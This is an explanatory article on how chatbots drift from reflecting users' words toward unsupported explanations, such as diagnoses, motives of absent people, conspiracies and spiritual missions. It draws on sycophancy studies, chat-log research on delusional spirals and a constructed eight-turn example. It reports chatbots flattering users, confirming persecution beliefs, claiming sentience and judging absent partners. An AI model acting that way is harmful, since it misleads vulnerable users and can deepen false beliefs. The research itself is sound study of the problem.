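# Drift toward unsupported explanations in long chatbot conversations about personal problems

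## What is the drift, and what does it look like?

People ask chatbots about their own lives, such as why they lose their temper, why a partner has gone quiet, or why they never finish anything. Chatbots are programs that converse in ordinary language. The best-known ones, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, run on large language models, which are neural networks trained on enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next. *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026), an article by psychiatrists and AI researchers, gives estimates of 2 to 24 percent for how common it is to use chatbots for companionship, emotional support or relationship advice.

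Drift is a gradual change in the kind of answer a chatbot gives, over one conversation or a series of them. Many conversations about personal problems consist of a question and a sensible answer, but in others the answer does not satisfy the user, who keeps asking. In these longer conversations, the chatbot's early replies restate what the user wrote. Later replies attribute the problem to a cause, such as a forgotten trauma, a partner's personality disorder, a scheme among colleagues, or a spiritual mission. Drift is a concern when it leads to an unsupported explanation, which is a claim about a problem's cause or meaning that neither the conversation nor outside evidence gives good reason to believe.

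### How a chatbot writes a reply

A language model writes by predicting the next word or word fragment. It computes how likely each option is given the text so far, picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats until the reply is complete. The context is all the text the model reads before it starts. In a chat product, this includes more than the user's latest message. According to Dohnány and colleagues, it also includes the conversation so far, the system prompt (instructions from the developer or operator that come before anything the user types), and often a memory store, where the product keeps information about the user from earlier sessions.

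The model does not change during a conversation, but the text it responds to grows. When the user sends a fifth message, the context also contains the first four messages and the chatbot's four replies. The context shows who wrote each message, but it does not mark a guess in the third reply as unconfirmed. The model then generates its fifth reply from text that includes that guess. *“AI Psychosis” in Context* (2026), a study of how conversation history shapes responses to delusional beliefs, describes some models as treating earlier dialogue as "a worldview to inherit" and others as treating it as "evidence to evaluate".

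A model trained only to predict text will continue whatever text it is given. Developers turn it into an assistant through post-training, a second round of training that works partly by rewarding replies that people or other models rate highly. In the best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback, human raters score sample replies, and the training makes replies like the high-scoring ones more likely. Post-training gives the model a persona, the character it plays, which by default is a helpful assistant. The model tends strongly toward this persona, but it can write as a stern examiner or a mystic if the context suggests such a character.

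Another product is sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear rather than what is accurate or warranted. *Characterizing the spiral*, a paper on how AI-associated delusions may arise, notes that the term has come to cover the validation of beliefs, their elaboration, effusiveness and emotional mirroring. In a conversation about a personal problem, these behaviors can occur separately. A reply can be warm without endorsing anything the user believes. It can also please the user by disagreeing, as when it replaces their own modest account ("maybe I'm just lazy") with a more flattering one.

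Elaboration is the form that matters most for drift, because it puts new claims into the conversation. Someone who answers every reply with "but why?" has stated no opinion for the chatbot to echo, but evidently wants a further answer, and a sycophantic model will tend to provide one. The question is also mild user pushback, which means that the user rejects or challenges the chatbot's answer. Dohnány and colleagues list a separate weakness they call overcorrection bias, in which models doubt and revise their first answers too readily when challenged. Model pushback is when the chatbot challenges something the user has said.

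### Reflection, interpretation and assertion

The earliest famous chatbot could hardly drift in this sense. Weizenbaum (1966), in *ELIZA*, described a program that mostly repeated users' own words back to them. It scanned each sentence for a keyword, split the sentence using a template attached to that keyword, and reassembled the pieces into a reply. Given "It seems that you hate me", one template picked out "you" and "me", dropped the opening, and produced "What makes you think I hate you". Any sentence of the form "I am X" could become "How long have you been X", whatever X meant.

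When a sentence contained no keyword, the program fell back on a content-free remark or retrieved a reply it had made from an earlier sentence. In the paper's sample conversation, a user who has mentioned that a boyfriend insisted on the visit later types the single word "Bullies". ELIZA replies with a question about whether that has anything to do with the boyfriend having made the user come. This question is as close as the program gets to a theory of the user's troubles, and the user supplied both halves of the connection it suggests.

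Weizenbaum modeled ELIZA's script on a psychotherapist because a therapist can seem to know nothing about the world without the patient finding it strange. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist replies "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes there is a reason for the request. Weizenbaum wrote that the speaker credits the partner with background knowledge, insight and reasoning that the speaker is actually supplying. ELIZA's users could read depth into its replies, but modern chatbots' replies already have content, such as named conditions, plausible accounts of a childhood, and motives for people the user has described only in a paragraph of complaint.

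ELIZA imitated therapists who followed the American psychologist Carl Rogers. In *Significant Aspects of Client-Centered Therapy*, Rogers (1946) asked counselors to convey understanding through "sensitive reflection and clarification of the client's attitudes", and to refrain from questioning, probing, blame, interpretation, advice, suggestion, persuasion and reassurance. He also asked them to set diagnosis aside. For Rogers, accepting what a client said involved neither approval nor disapproval, so a reply that opens by praising the user's remarkable self-awareness goes beyond reflection. This neutrality and the ban on reassurance make it inaccurate to describe sycophantic chatbots as merely too Rogerian, as people sometimes do.

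*Behind the Mirror* (Arnold, 2014), a close reading of how Rogers's ideas changed, gives the rules in their strictest early form. The counselor could base a clarification only on what the client had already said, and could clarify only an insight the client had already had. Rogers later warned that a reflection phrased as a statement sets the therapist up as an authority on what the client feels, so the therapist should keep it tentative and open to correction.

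One of the examples that Arnold takes from Rogers shows how little separates a reflection from something else. A client thinks his wife is inconsiderate, and the suggested response is "You feel that she is pretty selfish." Without the first three words it would be a verdict on a woman who is not in the room. Three kinds of reply lie along this line:

- A reflective response restates or asks about what the user said and adds no new claim about its cause. (The category is a little wider than Rogers's own, since he excluded questions.) "You feel that she is pretty selfish" belongs here.
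- A tentative interpretation adds a possible cause and leaves the user free to reject it: "I wonder whether you feel taken for granted at home. Does that fit?"
- An asserted explanation states the cause as a fact: "She treats you this way because she is a narcissist."

The wording of a reply doesn't reliably show whether it reflects what the user said or adds a new claim. "It sounds like you carry a deep abandonment wound" opens like a reflection, but if the user has said nothing about abandonment, it is a tentatively worded assertion. Readers can tell the difference by checking whether the user had already expressed the idea.

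Interpretation is not a fault in itself. Arnold reports that by 1957 Rogers had accepted that interpretations can convey empathy if the therapist offers them sensitively. It is also hard to only reflect back what someone says when they want an answer. Rogers quotes a young minister in training whose clients kept asking for a hint, some possibilities, or the next step. The minister wondered whether it was right "to leave a person helpless, when you might show him the way out". His concern is reasonable, since a paraphrase doesn't answer a direct question. The problem with drift is that the chatbot offers unsupported explanations as the way out.

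### When is an explanation unsupported?

Three questions separate an explanation with some support from one without:

1. What does the claim rest on? Something the user reported, something established about people in general, or only an earlier reply from the chatbot?
2. Which rival explanations fit the same facts equally well?
3. What would count against it? Is there anything the user could report, or find out, that would lead a reasonable person to drop it?

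An unsupported explanation can be true. A chatbot that tells a stranger that they have a difficult relationship with their father will be right fairly often, because many people do. The claim is still unsupported if nothing in the conversation pointed to it. General knowledge alone doesn't support a claim about a particular person either. It may be well established that anxious people avoid social occasions, which makes anxiety a reasonable candidate when someone avoids them, but that person may instead be tired or short of money, or may have outgrown their friends.

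The question about rivals has an exact form in probability theory. For two competing explanations A and B, and some piece of evidence E:

odds of A over B after E = odds before E × (probability of E if A is true ÷ probability of E if B is true)

Evidence favours one explanation over another only if it is more likely under the first. Suppose people who fear judgment cancel six plans in ten, and overworked people cancel five in ten. A cancelled plan then multiplies the odds that someone fears judgment, rather than being overworked, by only 1.2.

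A message that reads "but why?" provides even less evidence. Either an overworked person or a frightened one might type it, so it doesn't favour any particular new explanation. At most it counts slightly against the explanation just offered, and only on the generous assumption that people recognise the true causes of their own behaviour when they hear them.

### A constructed example

The conversation below is invented, and it compresses the drift into eight turns, though in practice it may take far longer. The user first asks why they keep cancelling on friends, then answers each reply with "but why?".

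| Turn | New evidence from the user | Substance of the chatbot's reply | What the reply added without evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Plans with friends keep ending in a same-day cancellation; relief follows, then guilt | The user makes plans, cancels on the day, and feels relieved and then guilty | Nothing |
| 2 | None | A question about what the hour before the last cancellation was like | Nothing |
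| 3 | None | Perhaps the user is already tired by evening, and cancelling buys some rest; does that fit? | Tiredness, as an open guess |
| 4 | None | The user cancels out of fear that the friends will judge them | A fear, as a fact |
| 5 | None | This is social anxiety, together with an avoidant attachment style | A disorder and a personality label |
| 6 | None | Someone close made the user feel unwanted in early childhood, and the user has buried the memory | An event, a culprit, and a reason why the user cannot recall either |
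| 7 | None | It was a parent, who withheld affection out of envy of the child's sensitivity | A motive for a person who is not present |
| 8 | None | That sensitivity is a gift, and the cancellations are the soul clearing room for a calling | A spiritual purpose |

The user gives all the evidence in the first message. In turn 2 the chatbot rightly asks for more, but the user doesn't provide any. The chatbot's guess in turn 3 goes beyond what the user said, but it is modest, recognisably a guess, and something most people would accept from a friend. The user could also refute it in a sentence ("no, I'm wide awake, I just can't face it").

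The problem starts at turn 4, when the chatbot drops its hedge without justification. From then on, it treats what it said in its previous reply as settled and looks for a cause. The diagnosis in turn 5 explains a fear that only the chatbot has mentioned. A clinician would want to know how long this had gone on, in which situations, and what else was happening in the person's life before using such a label. Turn 6 is worse because it also explains why the user has no memory of the event, so failing to remember it now looks like confirmation, and nothing the user could say would count against the explanation.

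The replies also become less likely to be true as they become more detailed. A generous estimate would give the fear in turn 4 a 50 percent chance of being real, and each of the next three claims a 50 percent chance of being true if the earlier ones are. The chance that all four are true would then be about 6 percent (0.5⁴). The user may well feel they are getting closer to the root of the problem, because each answer sounds deeper than the last.

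If the user's fourth message had said that they cancel only on large groups, never on one particular friend, and spend the afternoon rehearsing what to say, there would have been some evidence of a fear of judgment, and the chatbot could reasonably have suggested it. Helpful conversations often move from restatement to explanation. But in the constructed example, the chatbot's explanations change without any new evidence to support them.

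### Four kinds of unsupported explanation

In turns 5 and 6, the chatbot gives the user psychological labels: a disorder, an attachment style, a trauma. These are the most ordinary unsupported explanations and the easiest to mistake for expertise, because they use clinical terms. A professional who examined the user could, in principle, confirm or reject a diagnosis, although a supposedly buried memory is much harder to confirm or rule out.

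Explanations that ascribe motives or disorders to absent people, as in turn 7, are also weak because the only witness is the user, who is usually in the middle of a quarrel, and the absent person cannot reply. A small simulation by Dohnány and colleagues started from a similar situation, in which a worker says that colleagues did not invite them to lunch and asks whether the exclusion was deliberate. One copy of GPT-4o-mini played the worker, with varying degrees of built-in paranoia. Another played the chatbot, in one of six personas that ranged from inquisitive to paranoia-reinforcing. A third served as a model grader, a language model that labels or scores another model's replies, and rated the paranoia in each message from 1 to 10.

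Across 300 ten-turn conversations, paranoia in the worker's messages predicted paranoia in the chatbot's next reply (regression coefficient 0.45), and paranoia in the chatbot's replies predicted paranoia in the worker's next message (0.37). Copies of one model played both the worker and the chatbot, and the researchers had told some of the chatbots to be paranoid, so the figures don't measure how often this happens to people. They do show the two copies reinforcing each other's paranoia about a missed lunch, with no new facts about the colleagues.

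Explanations involving hidden plots extend the same move from one absent person to many, and add secrecy. The explanation may be that colleagues have coordinated, that the employer is watching, or that apparent accidents are signals. Morrin, Nicholls and colleagues (2026), a group that includes psychiatrists at King's College London, report in *Playing with the dials of belief* that worries about surveillance or control are a recurrent theme in severe cases. They describe the chatbot in these cases as amplifying a concern the user already had, by supplying a coherent story and selectively cited evidence. Belief in a plot is hard to give up because a lack of evidence is what a person would expect if the plot were succeeding. Real conspiracies exist, and a user who reports an incriminating email has supplied evidence of one, but a feeling of being left out has too many other possible explanations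 to show that there is a plot.

Spiritual causes, such as the calling in turn 8, can't be tested against ordinary evidence. No observation would count against a claim that someone's soul has arranged their cancellations. The explanation is objectionable because the chatbot introduced it, as the cause of a practical problem, to a person who had mentioned nothing of the kind. Being untestable does not alone make it objectionable, since the same is true of much religious belief. Missions and messianic roles recur in the cases that Morrin and colleagues discuss, alongside stories in which reality is a simulation. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, a case report, describes a patient whose symptoms a chatbot recast as part of an AI-enhanced spiritual awakening.

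These kinds of explanation mix freely. A story about a jealous parent can turn into one about a family that has conspired to suppress the user's gift, and then into one about the gift's purpose.

### Hallucination, psychosis and religious conversation

Drift differs from hallucination, which in the technical sense means generating false information with apparent confidence, such as a court case that never took place or a book its supposed author never wrote. A hallucination can occur in the first reply to a neutral question, and someone with access to the records can usually expose it. Drift develops over multiple replies, and the explanation it produces may be impossible to check or may even turn out to be true. The two can occur together, as when a chatbot invents a study to back up an unsupported diagnosis.

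Psychosis is a condition of a person, so no chatbot reply can amount to it. The user in the constructed example might read turn 8 and not take it seriously. The main sign of psychosis at issue here is delusion, which the American diagnostic manual DSM-5 defines roughly as a fixed belief that does not yield to conflicting evidence. In *Rethinking AI Psychosis*, Nielsen and Osler (2026) point out that psychosis has no agreed definition. They favour an account in which it involves estrangement from the world shared with other people and rigid entrenchment in a private perspective, and is a psychiatric concern only when there is also distress, dysfunction or suffering.

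Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues (2026) stress in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* that two users can write much the same words in very different states of mind, and that a transcript does not reliably show which state a person is in.

The drift is most severe in delusional spirals, long exchanges in which user and chatbot build up and reinforce a false belief. Newspapers call the result "AI psychosis". According to Morrin and colleagues, the false beliefs in cases so far have often centred on the chatbot itself, while hallucinations in the psychiatric sense and disordered thinking have been uncommon. They warn clinicians against applying the label to every case, since some may be better explained by a mood disorder, drug use, dementia, or an obsessive–compulsive condition in which the person keeps seeking reassurance. Such reassurance-seeking could look much like repeatedly asking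 a chatbot for explanations for hours. Nielsen and Osler object to the label for a similar reason. It groups people by what their beliefs are about, but a belief about an AI, like a belief about spying neighbours, can occur in several disorders that need different treatment.

Ordinary religious conversation is harder to distinguish from the drift by definition. Nielsen and Osler note that the usual criteria for delusion do not cleanly separate it from religious experience, superstition or conspiratorial thinking, and that a judgment always depends on the person's culture. Intensity is not a sign of illness either. Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues mention users who report "spiritual awakening" experiences that can be profound and destabilising but that psychiatry does not recognise as mental illness.

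Whether a spiritual claim counts as drift depends on where it came from and how the chatbot put it, not on whether the belief is healthy or true. There is no drift when a Catholic asks how their church understands suffering and gets an account of Catholic teaching, or when a Buddhist asks for help thinking about a quarrel in Buddhist terms, because the user chose the religious perspective. There is drift when someone asks about cancelled dinners and the chatbot tells them, some turns later, that they have a spiritual mission. Some cases are mixed, such as when a believer asks whether God is behind a run of bad luck. The chatbot can then describe what that person's tradition holds about providence without claiming that God caused the bad luck.

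### Epistemic drift and other proposed terms

The most widely used term so far for what may happen to the user in these conversations is "epistemic drift", from the psychiatrist Hamilton Morrin and co-authors. They use it for "gradual, cumulative shifts in what feels true or plausible", and place it on a spectrum that ends in fully formed conviction, with AI-associated delusions at the extreme. Nielsen and Osler quote an earlier, darker definition of theirs, a "progressive weakening of confidence in shared reality or accepted knowledge structures". The two definitions are not quite the same, because someone could come to find a new idea plausible without losing confidence in anything. In the newer paper, Morrin and colleagues acknowledge that a user might call the same change expansion.

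Both formulations describe a change in a person's beliefs, whereas drift in the plain sense is a change in a chatbot's answers. Either can happen without the other. A chatbot may go through all eight turns of the example without changing the user's beliefs, and a user may grow more certain of something while the chatbot only repeats its agreement. Nielsen and Osler introduce the term "existential drift" for a change in a person's whole sense of what is real.

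The psychiatrist Marlynn Wei has a more elaborate scheme, summarised in her *Psychology Today* column *When AI Feels Real* (2026), with eight forms of drift in three orders. Conversational, relational and temporal drift arise from the interaction itself. In relational drift, the user goes from treating the chatbot as a tool to treating it as a partner and then as an authority. Temporal drift is a loss of grounding in time. Identity, reality testing and epistemic drift follow as the person internalises the interaction. In reality testing drift, the user treats the chatbot's replies as confirmation, when they are information that a human still needs to check. Autonomy and moral drift come last and affect decisions and actions.

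These are proposals and have not been measured. According to the column, the eight forms align with patterns in a study of chat logs from 19 people who reported delusional spirals, but this does not show that the forms are distinct from one another or that they occur in the order given. Epistemic drift is also tentative. Morrin and co-authors derive it from clinical observation and reported cases, and place it within a theory of how people update beliefs that they offer as a framework. Measuring it would require data from users as well as transcripts. Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues suggest asking people after a short conversation how certain they feel, whether they would still consider counterevidence, and how strong their urge to continue is.

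## How often does it happen in real conversations?

No published study appears to have directly measured how often this drift happens. To do so, researchers would need to take a large sample of conversations about personal problems and label each chatbot reply as a reflective response, a tentative interpretation or an asserted explanation. They would also have to check whether the user had supplied new evidence before each change from one type of reply to another. Researchers have instead counted related things, such as sycophantic conversations, replies that confirm false beliefs, and messages that endorse a delusion.

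The figures range from under 0.1% to over 70%, and much of the spread comes from different denominators. Some figures are percentages of all conversations with a chatbot, some of conversations in which people asked for advice, and some of messages in the logs of people who had already come to harm.

### Requests for advice

The best evidence on ordinary cases is Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026). Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, took a random sample of 1 million conversations from March and April 2026 and filtered it for unique users, which left about 639,000. It then used a classifier to identify 37,657 conversations, or about 6%, in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. Health and wellness accounted for 27% of these, careers for 26%, relationships for 12% and personal finance for 11%.

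Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded each conversation for sycophancy, based on whether Claude was willing to push back, held its position when challenged, kept its praise in proportion and spoke frankly. It found sycophancy in 9% of conversations overall, 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Relationships were a more common topic than spirituality and accounted for the largest number of sycophantic conversations. They were the topic of 12% of all conversations and about a third of the sycophantic ones. The rate across all topics other than relationships was about 7%.

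Anthropic describes relationship conversations in which Claude agreed outright that the other party was in the wrong, although it had only the user's account, and others in which it helped users find romantic intent in ordinary friendly behavior because they had asked it to. Both are unsupported explanations of an absent person's conduct, and Claude could give either one to a user who shows no sign of delusion or illness.

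Sycophancy and unsupported explanation only partly overlap, however. Calling an expensive purchase "a great investment in yourself" is sycophantic but doesn't explain anything. If Claude tells someone they cancel plans because of a buried childhood memory, the explanation is unsupported, but the grader might not flag it because Claude is neither agreeing with the user nor praising them. The sample also consists of people who asked what to do, so the classifier may have left out many conversations in which people asked why they do something, such as why they keep cancelling on friends. The 25% figure for relationships could therefore overestimate or underestimate the rate of unsupported explanations.

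The figures on user pushback are the closest match to cases where a user keeps rejecting the answer. People pushed back in 21% of relationship conversations, compared with an average of 15% in other domains. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of the conversations with pushback and in 9% of those without. Anthropic's explanation is that Claude is trained to be helpful and empathetic, and that pressure combined with a one-sided account makes it harder for Claude to stay neutral. The company later built training scenarios from these patterns of pushback.

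The doubling is weaker evidence than it looks. One of the grader's criteria is whether Claude holds its position when challenged, and Claude can fail that only if someone challenges it. Conversations with pushback are probably also longer, so they contain more replies that could be sycophantic. The reported rates are also slightly inconsistent. If people pushed back in about 16% of all guidance conversations, rates of 18% and 9% would give an overall rate slightly above 10%, but Anthropic reports 9%. Rounding accounts for some of the gap, and the 15% may be a plain average of the domains, not weighted by their size.

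It is also unclear whether a bare "but why?" would count as pushback. Anthropic's examples are people who criticize Claude's first assessment or supply a flood of one-sided detail. That detail gives Claude more information, though all of it comes from the same person.

Each conversation received a single verdict, so the figures don't separate conversations in which Claude flattered the user at once from those in which it resisted for thirty replies and then gave in. Only the second kind is drift. In the one example Anthropic mentions of a change under pressure, a user asked whether their text messages were anxious and clingy, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer after the user objected. The published figures don't include how often that happens.

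### Distorted beliefs in 1.5 million conversations

Three months earlier, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), from Anthropic, the ACS Research Group and the University of Toronto, looked for more serious problems in a larger sample. *Who's in Charge?* analyses 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, on any subject, from one week in December 2025. The researchers looked for what they call disempowerment, which covers false beliefs about reality, value judgments that are not really the user's own, and actions that conflict with the user's values.

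The part that bears most on drift is "reality distortion potential", meaning that a conversation could lead a user to form distorted beliefs. The researchers rated it on four levels:

- None: Claude gives accurate information, corrects misunderstandings and is suitably modest about what it knows.
- Mild: Claude is sycophantic, or lets a minor factual error pass.
- Moderate: Claude validates questionable beliefs, fails to challenge misperceptions, or gives biased information.
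- Severe: Claude confirms delusional beliefs, such as a government plot, or provides fabricated information.

A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first screened out conversations with nothing relevant in them, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest. Opus rated about 1,100 conversations as severe, which is 0.076% of all conversations in the sample, or one in 1,300. Sharma and colleagues calculate that at this rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 severe ones.

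The severe category includes fabricated information as well as confirmed delusions, so a hallucinated court case could qualify. The grader's ratings may also be wrong. More than 95% fell within one level of a human's rating on a four-level scale, but by that standard a "severe" from the model and a "moderate" from the human count as agreement. Because severe ratings are so rare, even a small error rate could greatly inflate the count. If the system wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, those errors would account for 750 of the 1,100. The count probably also misses some severe cases, since the screening step discarded roughly a tenth of the conversations it should have kept.

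Rates varied widely by subject. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three kinds of disempowerment, compared with about 5% each for society and culture and for healthcare and wellness. The rate was below 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of all use. The 8% includes conversations in which people had Claude write their romantic messages, so it overstates how often Claude distorted anyone's beliefs about a relationship.

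The 0.076% figure is compatible with the 9% from the guidance study. Guidance conversations were only 6% of the total, so the sycophantic ones were about 0.5% of all conversations, and much of what counted as sycophancy there would be mild or moderate on the scale above. Mild distortion is fairly common when people ask about their relationships, but outright confirmation of a delusion is rare in chatbot use as a whole.

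#### What the conversations contained

To protect privacy, Sharma and colleagues had a model describe each relevant conversation, grouped similar descriptions into clusters, and had a model summarize each cluster. In one severe cluster, users began by suspecting that they were being persecuted and asked "am I crazy?" Over 30 to 50 or more exchanges, Claude treated technical glitches, social media activity and coincidences of timing as proof of a coordinated conspiracy, using phrases such as "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN", and the users took each confirmation as evidence for a larger plot. In another cluster, users claimed to be prophets, shamans, chosen ones or God, and Claude affirmed these identities as literally true.

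In a third cluster, Claude judged users' romantic partners, calling them "toxic", "gaslighting" or "narcissistic" after hearing only one side. It also told users to leave or block them. These conversations ran from 15 to more than 200 exchanges. They are the closest of the three clusters to an ordinary quarrel, but most of them don't count toward the 0.076%, because Sharma and colleagues generally class a verdict on someone's character as a distortion of value judgment. They do include diagnostic claims such as "he is clearly a narcissist" under reality distortion, but as one of the less common mechanisms. The 0.076% is therefore too low as a rate of unsupported explanations, since it leaves out many of the claims about absent people.

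The researchers also looked at how the distortions arose, using 132 clusters that drew on 7,200 conversations with moderate or severe reality distortion potential. The most common mechanism was sycophantic validation of what the user already believed. The second most common was "false precision", in which Claude was too specific about something nobody could know. Fabrication was rare. The most common subject was a third person's mental state, so these conversations resemble ordinary questions, such as why a partner has gone quiet.

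In most of the reality distortion clusters, the distortion escalated over the conversation, taking in more beliefs or moving further from reality. Distortions of value judgment mostly stayed at the same level, as users kept asking for verdicts about the same situation. This is the only result from a sample of this size that bears on change within a conversation, and it fits the idea of drift. But Claude Opus 4.5 judged the trajectory from summaries of whole clusters, and a summary of many conversations can easily hide the ones that didn't escalate. The study also doesn't separate the user's contribution to escalation from the chatbot's. In the persecution cluster, users brought the suspicion and kept enlarging it, whereas in the constructed example of the cancelled dinners, the user added nothing after the first message and the chatbot did all the enlarging.

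In 0.048% of conversations, users showed signs of having adopted a distorted belief and acted on it, for example by ending a relationship or sending a confrontational message. Sharma and colleagues regard this as a lower bound, because people who act on a belief often don't come back to report it. They also found that moderate and severe cases became more common in conversations users submitted as feedback between late 2024 and late 2025, particularly after May 2025. The cause is uncertain. The mix of people who sent feedback may have changed, and users tended to approve of the affected conversations more than of others.

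### Change over weeks and within a session

Claude's users are not representative of chatbot users in general. *The Illusion of Agreement with ChatGPT* (2026), a study of what users write about ChatGPT's sycophancy, includes an ordinary case of drift. A user asked ChatGPT for advice about firing someone at work, and it recast the employee as a villain, which the user had never intended. The employee could not answer, but the user was apparently well enough to notice and object. About 2.56% of the discussion that the researchers collected concerned delusions, but that figure is a share of complaints and doesn't measure how often this happens in ChatGPT conversations.

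Two other studies followed how a chatbot's replies changed, though they tracked something other than unsupported explanations. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026), an audit of AI companions in conversations with vulnerable people, compared GPT-4.1's replies from week to week over four weeks. What the researchers call "corrective friction", a category close to model pushback, rose from 2.9% of replies to 6.0% when a different model, Claude Opus 4.8, labelled the raw conversations without access to the original labels. The users' states of vulnerability did not shift detectably, so a change in the kind of state does not explain the rise, although people may have disclosed more within the same state. Pushback was still rare in the fourth week, but the result is a reason not to assume that chatbots always drift toward agreement. It covers one model over weeks, and pushback could still decline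 within a single long evening.

*Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants* (2026) analyses drift within 449 sessions between older adults and a voice assistant. The researchers labelled all 4,338 of the assistant's turns and found drift in 455, across 160 sessions. In five of the six types of session, drift was rare at the start and most frequent in the later middle. In sessions on physical wellness, it rose from 3% of turns in the first tenth of the session to 38% in the seventh. In sessions of social conversation, it never exceeded 11%.

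These researchers studied how faithfully the assistant delivered care sessions, and they use "drift" to mean functional, boundary and process drift. None of these categories describes a move toward unsupported explanations, so the 38% figure can't be used to estimate how often that happens. Their method is still the right one for this question. If researchers labeled each turn and recorded its position in the conversation, they could plot how often a chatbot asserts causes at turn 2, turn 10 and turn 50. The large studies of Claude did not report anything like this.

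### Nineteen people who reported harm

Research on severe cases covers far fewer people in much more detail. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) obtained complete chat logs from 19 people who said a chatbot had harmed them psychologically, or from their families. Some answered a survey that ran from September 2025 to January 2026. Others came through the Human Line Project, a non-profit support group for people emotionally harmed by AI, and journalists referred a few whose stories they had investigated. The researchers excluded eight logs in languages other than English, some they could not parse, and any that showed no evidence of delusions.

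The study included only participants who reported harm and whose logs contained delusional thinking, so it cannot show how common delusional spirals are. It also had no comparison group of heavy users who came to no harm, so researchers cannot tell from the logs which chatbot behaviors are specific to spirals. Moore and colleagues state that their categories describe these participants and cannot distinguish delusional conversations from others.

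The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. The median conversation had 14 messages and the longest had 5,067. Where the researchers could identify the model, 81% of the messages came from chats with GPT-4o, the version of ChatGPT that became notorious for sycophancy. One person accounts for 31% of all messages, and two people account for nearly half. Most of the percentages below are therefore averages of the participants' individual rates, so a person with 125 messages counts as much as one with 121,415.

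After reading samples of the logs, the team drew up 28 codes for things a user or chatbot might do in a message. Six cover sycophancy and eight cover delusional content, such as claims that the chatbot is sentient. Another eight cover self-harm and violence, four cover romantic or friendly attachment, and two cover the user's isolation or psychiatric diagnosis. The team then used a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, to score how well each code applied to each message, with the three previous messages as context.

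To test this, the researchers took 20 messages for each code, 560 in all, and had three people label each one. They report agreement as kappa, a statistic that is 0 when raters agree no more than chance would produce and 1 when they agree perfectly. Across all codes, kappa was 0.57 between the model and the majority of the humans, and 0.61 among the humans themselves. These averages conceal large differences between codes:

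| What the chatbot's message does | Average share of chatbot messages | Kappa, model and humans | Kappa among humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affirms or encourages the user | 65.0% | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| Brings in metaphysical themes | 41.7% | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Ascribes grand significance to the user or the chat | 37.5% | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| Summarizes what the user said | 36.3% | 0.36 | 0.74 |
| Endorses a delusion | 29.4% | 0.49 | 0.60 |
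| Claims or implies that it is sentient | 21.2% | 0.89 | 0.79 |

The 37.5% rate for grand significance is the most quotable figure and among the least reliable. One example is a chatbot telling a user that their idea "becomes multibillion-dollar IP". In the test, the model applied this code to 13 messages, and the majority of human raters agreed on only 4 of them. If that held for all the logs, the true rate would be about 12%. But 13 messages are far too few to make that correction with any confidence, and the raters hardly agreed with one another about what counts as grand. In one disputed case, the researchers side with the model against two of the raters. The safest conclusion is that chatbots often told these users they were doing something momentous, though nobody has yet established the rate.

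The result on metaphysical themes is much firmer. The code covers talk of awakening, emergence and consciousness, which both people and the model could identify easily. Both users and chatbots mentioned these themes in every log, on average in 19.3% of users' messages and 41.7% of chatbots' messages. The chatbots' higher rate does not show that they raised the subject first. Their messages may be longer, leaving more room for a mention.

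#### Is a summary sycophantic?

One of the six sycophancy codes covers summaries in which the chatbot restates what the user said to show that it has understood. The code excludes interpretations that add new content. Such a summary is very nearly a reflective response, which Rogers recommended and which chatbots abandon as they drift toward unsupported explanations. The sycophancy category therefore groups replies that assume very little about the user with replies that tell users their thoughts have cosmic importance.

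In Moore and colleagues' reading of the logs, the chatbot's summaries often opened a longer routine in which it rephrased the user's idea, extended it, and then told the user how exceptional it was. One summary they cite credits a user with having "essentially outlined a system" that stores magnetic energy in a plasma arc. It adds no new claim, but it presents the user's physics as an accomplishment. Rogers's formula, "You feel that…", would instead have presented it as the user's own claim.

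Still, the fault in these messages lies in the praise and the extension, which have their own codes in the codebook. A plain summary on its own should not count as sycophancy, and counting it makes a careful chatbot look worse than it is. Excluding all the summaries would have a limited effect on the share of messages with any sign of sycophancy, which would still be at least 65% because that many messages affirm the user.

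The March 2026 version of the paper gives the overall figure as more than 80% in one place and more than 70% in another. In their summary of the version published at FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, Moore and colleagues give only "more than 70%", which is the number to use. They still call the reflective summary the most common sycophantic code, although affirmation is far more common in the March version's frequency table.

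#### How the spirals began

Judging from short descriptions of the 19 logs, around four of these severe cases started with a personal problem. One user asked for career advice, came to use the chatbot as the main place to work through their thoughts, and ended up planning a wedding with one of the characters it played. Another went from talking about mental health and personal issues to believing that the chatbot was omniscient and sacred. A third discussed mental health before turning to AI consciousness, and a fourth moved from sexual trauma and prophecies to cosmology. Personal questions can lead to a delusional spiral, but most of the other logs in this small group began with science fiction, physics, inventions, philosophy or creative writing.

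A companion study of the same logs, *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to a turn-by-turn measurement. The researchers used a model to flag each message that endorsed a delusion, which they define as apparent belief in something impossible or highly implausible. They left out jokes, stories and hypotheticals. Chatbots endorsed delusions in 28.6% of their messages and users in 15.3%. The model flagged about four-fifths of the messages that human raters had marked. Human raters would not have flagged a quarter of the chatbot messages it flagged, or a third of the user messages.

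Mehta and colleagues then used the order of the messages to estimate how strongly each side's delusional statements predicted later ones. They found that users and chatbots influenced each other, and that chatbots had a strong tendency to continue making delusional statements after earlier ones. The large studies lack this evidence about sequence. However, the analysis covers only delusions, so it would not count a chatbot's confident but unsupported claim that a user's mother was envious, since such a claim could be true.

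### Clinical records

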